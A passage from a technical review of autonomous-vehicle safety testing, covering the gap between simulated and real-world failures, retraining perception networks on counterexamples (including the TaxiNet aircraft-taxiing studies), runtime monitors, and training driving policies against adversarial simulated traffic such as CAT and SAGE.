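In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) design their scenarios so that the collision can be avoided. Each run starts about 4 seconds before the collision that would occur if both vehicles kept their speed and steering. At 13.4 m/s, this places a stationary car 54 m ahead, more than three times the stopping distance. When an oncoming car has drifted into the ego vehicle's lane, braking only softens the impact, so the ego vehicle has to steer to avoid a collision. It can avoid a car crossing from the side by braking or by steering slightly and passing in front.

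A simple rule that brakes for any object less than 2 seconds ahead avoided more than 90% of the collisions with stationary cars, which confirms that those collisions were avoidable. The same rule avoided none of the frontal or side collisions. The best planner in the study avoided 26% of the frontal collisions and 50% of the side ones. For the remaining runs, the argument that the collision was avoidable is based on the geometry.

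### Repeating simulated failures on a proving ground

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated failures with a real car on a test track. The car was a 2018 Lincoln with lidar and cameras, running version 3.5 of Baidu's Apollo software. They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and used the same software in the simulator.

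In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied how long the pedestrian waits before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and how long the hesitation lasts (1 to 3 seconds). The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so a pedestrian straight ahead could be only 40 cm from the bumper when the rule is broken. A pedestrian beside the car would have about 1.5 m of space.

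VerifAI ran 1,294 simulated tests, and about 2% violated the specification. The researchers used plots of the robustness value to choose two failures (F), three passes close to failures (M) and two passes surrounded by other passes (S). They excluded one group of failures that the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

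| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

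Of the eight track runs of simulated failures, five (62.5%) were unsafe, and in one of these the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of simulated passes, 14 (93.3%) were safe. If the simulated and track results were unrelated, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The percentages are rough, however. Even if the runs were independent, the true unsafe rate for simulated failures could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, and all eight of those runs came from just two tests.

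The one simulated pass that proved unsafe on the track may matter more than the three false alarms. About 1,270 simulated tests passed. If even 1% of those would fail on the track, they would add about 13 real failures, close to the roughly 16 expected if 62.5% of the simulated failures are real. The actual rate can't be estimated from the track results, because the researchers chose many of the passes for being close to failures.

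Some of the mismatch came from the test equipment. The platform couldn't start the dummy automatically at a set distance or time, so a person started it when a countdown ended. GPS errors shifted the car's starting position. Fremont and colleagues also list imprecise vehicle physics, differences in the camera and lidar data, and timing differences caused by running Apollo on different computers in the car and the simulator.

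To separate these causes, they recovered the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest mismatch in position or time. The simulated and real paths differed by 5 to 11 (metres or seconds), while repeated simulations of the same test differed by only 1 to 4. A large gap therefore remained even with the correct timings. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope inaccurately.

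The recordings also showed the likely cause of each of the six unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, the software switched between yielding to the pedestrian and going first, a planning failure that a test of the detector alone would have missed.

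The tests were expensive. Eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half day on about 25 runs.

### False alarms and missed failures

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) found larger mismatches with a small-scale car on indoor tracks. The study tested both an end-to-end network that steers from camera images and a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor. It also tried mixed reality, in which a real car drives on the real track while software adds virtual obstacles to its sensor data.

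| Test | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures of the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, same course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first row shows a false alarm, and the other two show failures that the simulator missed. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed every run both in simulation and on the real track. Its real failures therefore came from perception errors, which did not appear in simulation because the simulator's sensor data was clean. The samples are small and the car is toy-sized, but the results show that a simulator can overstate one driving system's failures and understate another's on the same course.

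### Platforms that generate camera images

Newer platforms address the perception gap by producing realistic camera images inside a closed loop. NeuroNCAP trains a neural renderer on about 20 seconds of recorded driving. The renderer can then show the street from new viewpoints and with cars in new positions. A planner receives the images and chooses a path, a vehicle model moves the simulated car, and the renderer produces the next images.

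Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end planners that also output the objects they detect. Without a final step that adjusts the path to avoid detected objects, UniAD hit the stationary car in 88% of runs and VAD in 96%. With that step, the rates fell to 35% and 29%. Poor images from the renderer could have caused the failures, so the researchers checked it in two ways.

When rendered images replaced real ones in ordinary recorded drives, UniAD's average error in planned position over 3 seconds rose only from 1.16 to 1.24 m, and its detection score barely changed. VAD's error rose from 1.01 to 1.16 m, and its detection score fell from 0.449 to 0.413. In the dangerous scenarios, both planners detected the inserted car at least 83% of the time at 5 to 15 m, although VAD detected a crossing car only 64% of the time at 15 to 25 m.

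The braking rule used the planners' own detections and still avoided most stationary cars, which is further evidence that the networks had detected the car and planned a path into it anyway. However, nobody repeated the scenarios with a physical car, so the collision rates are unconfirmed. The renderer can't handle pedestrians or rain, and it makes visible errors when objects are very close. The vehicle model leaves out friction and delays.

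*VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) later reported a frontal score of 2.38 out of 5 on NeuroNCAP, compared with 1.44 for VAD with the adjustment step. The benchmark gives 5 points for avoiding a collision and up to 4 for reducing the impact speed, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions.

The platform by Geng and colleagues generates images from the positions of lanes and vehicles, and adds hostile traffic. Of 500 recorded traffic segments, UniAD completed 87% without a hostile car and 40% with one. VAD completed 81% and 41%, respectively. Both conditions used the same image generator, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the hostile car caused the drop.

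The paper's validation of the images is weaker. By standard measures of visual similarity, the images were closer to real ones than those from two earlier generators. But UniAD's average precision at detecting objects was 18.5% on the generated images, against 37.9% on real ones. With detection this much worse, the planner may hit a hostile car that it could have avoided on a real road. The loop also runs only twice a second, so a car at 13.4 m/s covers 6.7 m between plans. The paper describes no check that the collisions were avoidable and no physical test.

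In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) compared generated images with a real drive. They drove a research car three times along a 450 m street in Munich, with a network steering from camera images at 20 km/h, and rebuilt the street in CARLA. The real car completed all three runs. With CARLA's ordinary graphics, the same network failed all three, after about a fifth of the route. With images reconstructed from the recording, it completed all three, although it was outside the permitted corridor around the real path 67% of the time, by about half a metre on average. The reconstructed images therefore removed a false alarm, but it is unknown whether they would also reproduce a real failure, because the real car never failed.

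Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and found that only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. They recommend running the same tests in simulation and in reality, then publishing how many fail in both, pass in both, fail only in simulation, and fail only in reality.

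### Accidents and attacks

Security researchers object to plausibility filters because an attacker chooses rare events on purpose. A filter based on a model of ordinary roads would discard the printed road pattern by Sato and colleagues, because the pattern would have a probability close to zero under that model. For an attack, a better measure is what the attacker would need, such as access to the detector, a large printer and enough time on the road to lay the pattern.

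Safety engineers answer that without filtering the list of failures, engineers spend time on crashes that won't happen, and their fixes can make ordinary driving worse. For example, a car that brakes for every parked vehicle that could jump into its lane would brake constantly in town and raise the risk of rear-end collisions.

The two positions conflict mainly over the likelihood estimate. Attackers also face physical limits, such as tyre grip and printable colours, and an attack that works only in a renderer harms nobody. Ranking accidents by likelihood and attacks by the resources they require, in separate lists, would meet both objections. The kind of repair then depends on whether the failure was avoidable. If the existing system could not have prevented a crash, retraining its driving policy won't help, but an extra sensor might.

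### What safety standards require

ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use. The developer has to explain why a detector's measured performance supports the claim that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for the detector itself.

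ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles published in 2024, addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs or other errors of an AI component. Developers derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle and then show that the component meets them.

In the braking example, the 2 m requirement and a half-second brake delay mean the detector must report an obstacle while it is still at least 24 m away. A detector could have an overall detection rate of 95% and still fail to do this.

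Simulated tests can support such an argument if the developer shows that the simulator is accurate enough for the claim. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues also points to ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any equipment fault, and to United Nations guidelines on assessing virtual test tools. The researchers call for measurable limits on how far a simulator may depart from reality before its results for a particular kind of test become unusable.

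## Does retraining a perception model on counterexamples repair the system?

An engineer who finds a realistic failure can add the images that misled the perception model to its training data and retrain the model. In experiments with a simulated car and a simulated aircraft, this usually made the system fail less often or less severely, but none of the retrained systems met its specification every time. In one aircraft study, adding ordinary images helped more than adding images of a known failure.

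### A braking system that recognises cows

In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues retrained the cow-recognising network that controlled the brakes of their simulated car. They used 800 of their 1,000 road images for training. The original network reached 95% accuracy on test images.

After a search found cow configurations that led to a collision, the researchers added counterexamples to the training images, retrained the network once with each of two loss functions, and reconnected each version to the brakes. Both retrained networks reached about 92% accuracy on validation images, but the car still hit the obstacle in the adversarial configuration.

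After retraining, the system hit the obstacle more slowly than before because the networks detected it earlier. The researchers don't give the speeds, but in the worked example, detecting the obstacle at 12 m instead of 5 m removes about 70% of the impact energy.

The added images were test images that the original network had misclassified, not images of the collisions that the search had found. The experiment therefore did not test whether training on the colliding configurations themselves would have prevented the crashes.

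There may also have been very few added images, judging by the results for one of the two loss functions. This is a hinge loss, the loss mentioned earlier that tolerates small mistakes. For a single image, it is

max(0, k + confidence in the wrong label − confidence in the right label)

The tolerance is −k. In a separate test, the researchers trained the network from scratch with five values of k. They measured its accuracy on the original test images and on the counterexamples, which the first network had gotten wrong.

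| k | Accuracy, original test images | Accuracy, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 11% |
| −0.01 | 77% | 0% |
| −0.05 | 52% | 67% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 89% |
| −0.25 | 51% | 77% |

Every figure in the last column is within one percentage point of a multiple of one ninth (1/9, 0/9, 6/9, 8/9 and 7/9), which suggests that the set contained only nine images. This fits the first network's 95% accuracy, which would have meant about ten errors on the 200 images not used for training. The rise from 11% to 89% would then be a difference of seven images. Adding nine images to a training set of 800 changes it by only about 1%, so it would be unsurprising that the car still crashed.

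The loss function also has a flaw that could explain the fall in accuracy on the original images. If the network gives both labels a confidence of 0.5, the loss is max(0, k), which is zero in all five rows. A network can therefore reach zero loss without learning to tell a cow from an empty road. This may be why the other error measure in the experiment stayed close to the value that guessing would give. If most of the nine counterexamples had the same correct label, a slight shift towards that label could raise accuracy on them from 0% to 89%.

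### Adding misclassified images in bulk

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues ran a much larger test on a network that detects cars. They built an image generator that pastes cars onto photographs of roads. Its 14 settings include the background, the number and position of the cars, and the brightness. Because the generator places every car, it can label the images automatically.

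The method works like VerifAI's search loop, but it tests the detector on single images instead of simulating whole runs. If the detector makes too many errors on an image, the software keeps the image as a counterexample and records its settings in an error table. When there are enough counterexamples, the researchers add them to the training set and retrain the detector.

An image counted as a counterexample if the detector's precision or recall on it fell below 75%. Precision is the share of reported cars that are real, and recall is the share of real cars that the detector reports.

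The first detector, trained on 1,500 generated images, had precision and recall of about 98% on 750 test images. The researchers could still find as many counterexamples as they wanted. They collected 1,500 with each of four sampling methods, added half of each set to the training data, and kept the other half for testing. For comparison, they trained a detector with standard augmentation, which randomly cropped, flipped and blurred half of the original images.

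| Images used for augmentation | Gain in precision | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped, flipped and blurred originals | 4.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Counterexamples, random sampling | 14.4 points | 14.6 points |
| Counterexamples, Halton sequence | 16.0 points | 14.6 points |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy sampling | 16.1 points | 6.2 points |
| Counterexamples, random but well separated | 14.9 points | 14.3 points |

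The gains are averages over five test sets containing only counterexamples. All four kinds of counterexample improved precision about three times as much as standard augmentation did. The sampling method mattered less, and the guided cross-entropy search gave the smallest gain in recall.

The comparison lacks an important control, a detector trained on 750 additional ordinary images from the same generator. Counterexamples contain new combinations of cars and roads, while cropped or blurred copies repeat scenes the detector has already seen. Part of the benefit may therefore come from new scenes in general. The test sets also favour any retrained detector, because the researchers chose images that the original detector got wrong. KING's held-out scenarios had the same problem.

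The researchers then repeated the loop with random sampling. In each round they tried adding four different quantities of images, from 8% to 50% of the original training set, and used the best detector in the next round. This table gives the precision of the best detector after each round.

| Detector | Original test images | First counterexamples | Second counterexamples | Third counterexamples |
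|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 98.5% | 69.6% | – | – |
| After round 1 | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | – |
| After round 2 | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
| After round 3 | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

Precision on ordinary images rose slightly in every round, so the added counterexamples did no harm there. Each new search still found images on which the improved detector did poorly, but the searches took longer. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat the growing search time as an informal sign that the detector is improving.

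### What the error table can explain

The error table covers features such as the colour of a car as well as the generator's settings. In one set of 500 counterexamples, the most common combination was a forest road with one white car driving away and the other cars facing the camera. The researchers conclude that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. But the combination appeared in only 13 of the 500 images, and they don't say how often it appeared in images that the detector got right.

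For numerical settings such as brightness, the paper uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. In one passage it treats a setting's large weight in this direction as a sign that the setting doesn't matter, and in another as a sign that the detector is sensitive to it. The analysis uses only failures, so it can't show on its own which settings separate failures from successes.

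The table still helped find more failures. Sampling near its patterns produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling and 287 for a Halton sequence. Adding 250 images found this way brought precision to 74.9% on the randomly sampled counterexamples, close to the 76.3% achieved with 750 randomly sampled images.

All these results are for single images. The researchers never connected the detector to a car's brakes, so its effect on collisions is unknown.

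### TaxiNet and the aircraft's shadow

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* measures how retraining affects a whole system and includes the control that the car-detection study lacks. The system is TaxiNet, an experimental design from Boeing. Like the taxiing aircraft in the reachability study, it combines a network that processes wing-camera images with a simple controller that steers towards the centreline.

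Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. To test a wider range of situations, the researchers also let it start up to 8 m away and used a weaker specification:

Φ = F G (distance from the centreline ≤ 1.5), with F covering the first 10 seconds

F, for "finally", means "at some moment". The aircraft has 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m of the centreline, and must then stay there until the 30-second run ends. Under the scoring rules for temporal logic, the robustness value is 1.5 minus the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline after the first 10 seconds.

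The researchers described the runway and weather in Scenic, used VerifAI to choose the conditions, and ran the system in the X-Plane flight simulator. They varied the starting position and heading, the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the rain, and six types of cloud. At first, Boeing didn't tell them which images the network had been trained on, so they had no hints about its weaknesses. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the details, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments.

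In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the specification in only 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. The researchers then repeated the failed tests they had found, replacing the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and heading, and the aircraft met the specification every time. The failures were therefore avoidable, and the errors came from the network, not the controller.

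Plotting the score against each condition showed that the aircraft did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also left the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along, where the typical score fell to about −30. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, and the camera images confirmed that the centreline and edge markings were hidden at the crossing.

The third problem was harder to explain. On cloudless days, the aircraft tracked the centreline well at noon but badly between 2 and 3 pm, although the runway was still bright and clear. Thick cloud made it perform worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm. The researchers compared the images and noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

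Two simulator tests checked whether the shadow caused the failures. Both fixed the starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, but the second also switched off shadows. The afternoon failures disappeared without shadows. This is stronger evidence than a pattern in a table of failures, because the two tests differed only in the suspected cause.

### Retraining TaxiNet

The researchers first trained new networks on images from the same broad range of conditions as the tests. They kept the number of images and the training settings the same as for the original network. One network used images chosen by random sampling, and another used images chosen with a Halton sequence. A third used images weighted towards the two worst parts of the runway, the crossing and the beginning.

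| Training images | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Broad, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| Broad, Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Weighted towards failures | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the broad images, which raised the success rate by 27 points with no increase in the number of images. They also removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, although nobody had added extra pictures of shadows. Part of this gain is expected because the training images and test runs came from the same Scenic program.

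The broad networks still failed at the crossing. For the weighted network, 50% of the training images came from the 400 m around the crossing, up from 20%. The first 400 m of the runway supplied 35%, up from 20%, and the other 1,200 m supplied 15%, down from 60%. This network did better at the crossing and rarely left the runway, but it usually strayed several metres from the centreline. It also tracked the centreline less accurately along the rest of the runway.

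They also took the network that had achieved 82%, added 20% more images to the broad, randomly sampled training set, and trained for another 20 passes through the data.

| Images added | Runs that met the specification |
|---|---|
| More images from the broad range | 85% |
| Images from a learned distribution of failures | 82% |
| Images of the crossing only | 73% |

The first row is the control, in which extra training on ordinary images gave a 3-point improvement. The second row used cross-entropy sampling to find where the network failed, and the sampler put about 95% of its starting positions within roughly 200 m of the crossing. Training on these images had no net benefit. Extra training on images of the crossing alone made the aircraft perform worse than before.

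With about 4,000 runs, chance variation in the tests is only about 1 point either way, so if these tests were of similar size, chance does not explain the difference between 85% and 73%. Variation between training runs is a greater concern, because the researchers report only one network for each set of images. A second network trained on the same images might score several points higher or lower.

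The researchers concluded that adding targeted images worked no better than making a larger training set from scratch. They also called a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, although Boeing had built TaxiNet only as a prototype.

### Why targeted images can make the system worse

Adding images from one place changes what the network learns to do well. Training minimises the average loss over the training images, and the success rate depends on the conditions in the tests. If q(x) is the share of training images with condition x and p(x) is its share of the tests, the two quantities are

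training loss = Σ q(x) · loss(x)

failure rate = Σ p(x) · (chance of failure in x)

When q weights the crossing more heavily than p does, the network can lower its training loss by improving at the crossing and getting worse on the rest of the runway. This happened to the weighted network.

The shift in q doesn't fully explain the drop to 73%, though. The 200 m around the crossing made up 10% of the broad training set. After the researchers added 20% more images, all from that stretch, its share rose to 30 out of 120, or 25%. Its share was also 25% for the weighted network, which achieved 86%. But the weighted network trained from scratch, and the researchers checked its progress on broad validation images, whereas the other network continued from earlier training, and they added crossing images to its validation set as well as its training set. The added validation images could have hidden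 the damage to the rest of the runway during training, but the researchers don't test that explanation.

The loss on each image is also a poor predictor of what the aircraft will do. Suppose one network always estimates the aircraft's position as 2 m too far to the right, and another alternates between 2 m too far right and 2 m too far left from frame to frame. Both have the same squared error on every image, but the first network's aircraft settles 2 m to the left of the centreline and violates the specification. The second network's errors produce steering corrections that mostly cancel out, so its aircraft stays near the centreline.

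Chakraborty and colleagues saw the same mismatch when they compared a taxiing network's errors with the states from which the aircraft left the runway. The aircraft recovered from some states where the network made a large error, but left the runway from others where the error was small. Changing the threshold for a "large" error didn't solve the problem. Training five networks and looking for disagreement between them didn't either, because in some dangerous states all five agreed on a wrong answer.

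### Giving more weight to the errors that matter

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, change the training to account for the consequences of an error. They calculate a risk ρ(s, ε), the future cost of making perception error ε in state s. A high value of this ρ is bad, unlike a high robustness value. The cost accounts for how the controller will react and for errors the network may make later. A setting α determines how cautious the calculation is. At α = 0, the risk is the average future cost, and as α approaches 1, it depends only on the worst outcomes.

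The researchers use this risk in two ways. They add it to the loss for each image:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ · ρ(s, ε)

where λ sets how much the risk counts. Their example is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, using position estimates from camera images. When the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the motor push it back. An estimate of 0 makes the motor do nothing, and the pendulum may fall. Both estimates are wrong by 0.2, but the new loss penalises the second one more.

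They also use the risk to decide where to collect images. The weight of a state is

w(s) = (highest risk of any error in s) − (risk of no error in s)

A state from which the system will fail regardless gets no weight. For the car in the worked example, the weight would be low when the obstacle is 60 m away, because later frames can correct an error, and high as the car approaches the 17 m boundary. The method resembles the earlier comparison between a perfect classifier and one that is always wrong, but it gives each state a number instead of marking it as relevant or irrelevant.

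| Pendulum experiment | Ordinary training | Risk-based training |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images, new loss | 234 steps before failure | 492 steps before failure |
| 50 images, chosen by weight | 152 steps before failure | 500 steps before failure |

The maximum was 500 steps, and the figures are averages over five trials. With only 50 images, the choice of images decided whether the pendulum stayed up. In another test, on a system that uses a camera to avoid other aircraft, the approach reduced the risk of collision by up to 37%.

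These results show that targeted images can help. This seems to conflict with the TaxiNet result, but the two methods choose images differently. The TaxiNet sampler concentrated on places where one network failed, nearly all in one part of the runway. Corso and colleagues sample every state in proportion to how much an error there could matter, so the images cover the whole range that the controller has to handle. None of these studies compares the two methods on the same system. The risk calculation also requires a model of the system's motion and a grid of states and errors, which is easy for a pendulum but takes far more computation for a car in traffic.

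### Retraining on failures found by reachability analysis

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues retrained a different, publicly available TaxiNet network. They had already used reachability analysis to estimate all the starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway. They took images from these states on one runway, in clear weather in the morning and at night, and labelled each with the aircraft's true position and heading. They then added the labelled images to the network's original training data and continued training it.

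The set of unsafe starting states shrank by 20%. The network's average prediction error over 125 random runs also fell by 10% on a second runway, which had supplied no failure images, so the improvement carried over to some extent to a new place.

The researchers had to repeat the failure images in the training set often enough to influence the network, while keeping enough of the original images that it didn't forget what it had learned. They didn't fully succeed. On the second runway, the retrained network was safer from some starting states and less safe from others. The aircraft also still left that runway where another one joined it from the right, a feature that the added images didn't include. Retraining the first TaxiNet had also failed to remove failures at a runway junction.

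They retrained the model only once and expect more rounds to help. The unsafe set shrank by 20%, but failures in operation may not fall by 20%, because the calculation counts every starting state equally and an aircraft may start from some states much more often than others.

### Catching the remaining failures during operation

In the same study, adding a monitor and leaving the network unchanged shrank the unsafe set more than retraining did. The researchers trained a second network to recognise images that lead to system-level failure, using the results of the reachability analysis as labels. Whenever this monitor flagged an image, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 m/s. This lowered the share of unsafe starting states from 25.75% to 14.83%, a 42% reduction.

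Slowing down gives the aircraft more time to turn, but it may also make the result look better than it is, because the analysis covers only 10 seconds and some aircraft may not have had time to leave the runway. If the monitor flags every image, at 25 images a second, an aircraft that starts at 5 m/s travels about 37 m in those 10 seconds instead of 50 m.

Setting the monitor to miss fewer failures makes it raise more false alarms. The researchers set its threshold using a separate set of labelled images, aiming to catch at least 99.5% of the dangerous ones. In tests on five runways in the evening, a time of day absent from its training data, it caught 99.2% on average, up from 98.0% with an ordinary threshold. The share of all images it classified correctly fell from 94.3% to 89.8%.

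On one of the two unseen runways, the detector classified only about 71% of images correctly. It caught 99.9% of the dangerous images there, so nearly all its errors were false alarms, and an aircraft using it would often slow down unnecessarily. The guarantee behind the threshold applies only to images similar to those used to set it. Recalibrating with images from the test conditions raised the average detection rate to 99.5% but lowered overall accuracy further, to 87.3%.

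## Does training against adversarial traffic make a driving policy safer?

Engineers can train a driving policy in traffic that a second program, the adversary, makes dangerous. This targets the policy's bad decisions, which retraining a perception network can't correct. In simulation, policies trained this way crash less often than policies trained only on recorded traffic, in both ordinary and dangerous traffic. The better methods achieve this without making the car too cautious to follow its route. The size of the benefit is less certain, and the policies still crash very often in simulation.

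KING made its driving policy safer on hand-written hazards by fine-tuning it on scenarios generated in advance for one version of that policy. Once a policy can handle such a set of scenarios, further training on them brings little benefit, so later methods generate new scenarios during training.

### How CAT picks a dangerous path

*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generated new hazards throughout training, using the driver's recent behaviour. This requires a fast generator. In the paper's comparison, STRIVE took about 153 seconds per scene and CAT took 3.3 seconds. At those rates, 10,000 scenes would take nearly 18 days with STRIVE and about 9 hours with CAT.

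The CAT experiments ran 500 traffic scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo's Open Motion Dataset in MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator. CAT keeps the first second of each nine-second scene and gives one other car a new path for the remaining eight.

The adversary looks for the path Y that is most probable if a collision happens. Bayes' rule splits this into three factors:

score(Y) = P(Y | X) × Σ over ego paths E of [ P(E | Y, X) × P(collision | E, Y) ]

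X stands for the map and the first second of traffic. The traffic prior, P(Y | X), is the probability that a driver would take path Y in ordinary traffic. P(E | Y, X) is the probability that the ego vehicle responds with path E, and the last factor is the probability that the two paths result in a collision. The product is larger for paths that are both plausible and likely to cause a collision.

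In practice, each round of training has five steps:

1. A network that predicts traffic proposes 32 paths for the other car, each with a probability.
2. CAT retrieves the driver's five most recent runs through the same scene and weights each by how probable its actions were under the policy.
3. It lays every proposed path over every recorded run. If the two cars first overlap at time step k, the collision factor is 0.99^k, and if they never overlap, it is zero.
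4. It picks the path with the highest total score.
5. The policy drives through the altered scene and learns from the result, and CAT adds the run to its records.

Suppose the five recorded runs are equally likely. Path A has a probability of 30% and hits one of the five runs, at step 20. Path B has a probability of 10% and hits four of them, at step 40. A scores 0.30 × 0.2 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.049, and B scores 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.054. CAT picks B, although A is three times as likely in ordinary traffic.

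The recorded runs predate the new path, so they don't show how the driver would respond to it. A driver that brakes in time can avoid a collision that CAT predicted. The attacks succeeded in 91% of scenes against a car that repeated its recorded movements, but in only 69% against a trained policy. That policy crashed in 14% of the same scenes without any attack.

### Fewer crashes at the same progress

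Zhang and colleagues trained driving policies on 400 of the scenes and tested them on the other 100. They compared CAT with training on recorded traffic alone, with rule-based attacks, and with collisions designed in advance against the ego vehicle's recorded path. The table's fourth column gives the crash rate divided by the share of the route completed, to distinguish safer driving from driving less.

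| Training traffic | Crashes, log replay | Route completed, log replay | Crashes per 100 full routes driven | Crashes, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 27 | 43.3% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 25 | 30.3% |
| Collisions designed in advance | 17.2% | 68.9% | 25 | 37.0% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 19 | 28.2% |

Training against rule-based attacks reduced crashes in log replay by about a fifth, but the car also covered less of its route. Relative to the distance it covered, it crashed almost as often as a car trained on recorded traffic. CAT reduced crashes by about a third with almost no loss of progress. Both methods choose among plausible paths, so CAT's advantage over collisions designed in advance supports updating the attacks as the driver changes.

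Over 100 test scenes, the drop from 19.9% to 13.4% is six or seven fewer crashes. The researchers report a spread of about one to two percentage points around each rate, but that spread doesn't measure how much the result depends on which 100 scenes they chose.

The adversarial test ran CAT against each finished policy, so every policy faced attacks made for it. However, the CAT policy had already trained on this kind of attack, because the same generator had produced its training traffic. The log-replay result avoids this problem because no adversary designed those scenes.

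In log replay, the other cars don't react to the ego vehicle. If it drives more slowly than it did in the recording, a car may hit it from behind, whereas a real driver could brake.

### Adjusting the strength of the attack

Training against rule-based attacks produced a timid driving policy, which suggests that an adversary can be too aggressive for training. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE, a scenario generator whose aggressiveness a designer can change without retraining.

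They start with a network that generates ordinary traffic and fine-tune two copies of it. Let A(Y) measure how dangerous a path is to the ego vehicle and U(Y) how unrealistic it is. With a weight w between 0.5 and 1, the two copies learn to favour paths with high values of

aggressive copy: w·A(Y) − (1 − w)·U(Y)

realistic copy: (1 − w)·A(Y) − w·U(Y)

Suppose w = 0.8. A reckless swerve with A = 0.9 and U = 0.6 scores 0.60 for the aggressive copy and −0.30 for the realistic one. A tight but ordinary merge with A = 0.4 and U = 0.1 scores 0.30 for the aggressive copy and 0 for the realistic one. Training therefore pushes the aggressive copy toward the swerve and the realistic copy toward the merge.

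To set the strength, SAGE averages the weights of the two networks:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)·θ_realistic + λ·θ_aggressive

Setting λ = 0 gives the realistic copy and λ = 1 the aggressive one. The two copies' weights can be averaged because both began as the same network, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense.

The fine-tuning adapts direct preference optimisation, a method first developed for language models. The generator receives pairs of paths, a better one Y₁ and a worse one Y₂, and training minimises

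−log σ( β·[ log( G(Y₁)/G₀(Y₁) ) − log( G(Y₂)/G₀(Y₂) ) ] )

Here G(Y) is the probability the generator now gives to a path Y, G₀(Y) is the probability the original network gave it, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the ratio G(Y)/G₀(Y) for the better path grows relative to the same ratio for the worse path. In SAGE, a path that leaves the road always counts as worse than one that stays on it, however dangerous the first path is. This prevents the generator from breaking road rules to cause collisions.

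Nie and colleagues gradually raise both λ and the share of scenes that contain an attack as they train the driving policy, so it trains on mild conflicts before severe ones and continues to train on ordinary driving. They report that this is more effective than earlier training methods.

### Training the adversary along with the driver

CAT's traffic network never changes, so as the driver learns to handle the paths the network usually proposes, the driver's remaining weaknesses may involve paths the network almost never proposes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, which alternates between training the adversary and training the driver.

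ADV-0 also changes the adversary's aim. CAT looks only for collisions, whereas the driver's reward also depends on progress and staying on the road. ADV-0's adversary tries to lower the driver's total return, so it can also find situations in which the car stalls at a junction or leaves its intended path. The ideal adversary picks paths with probability

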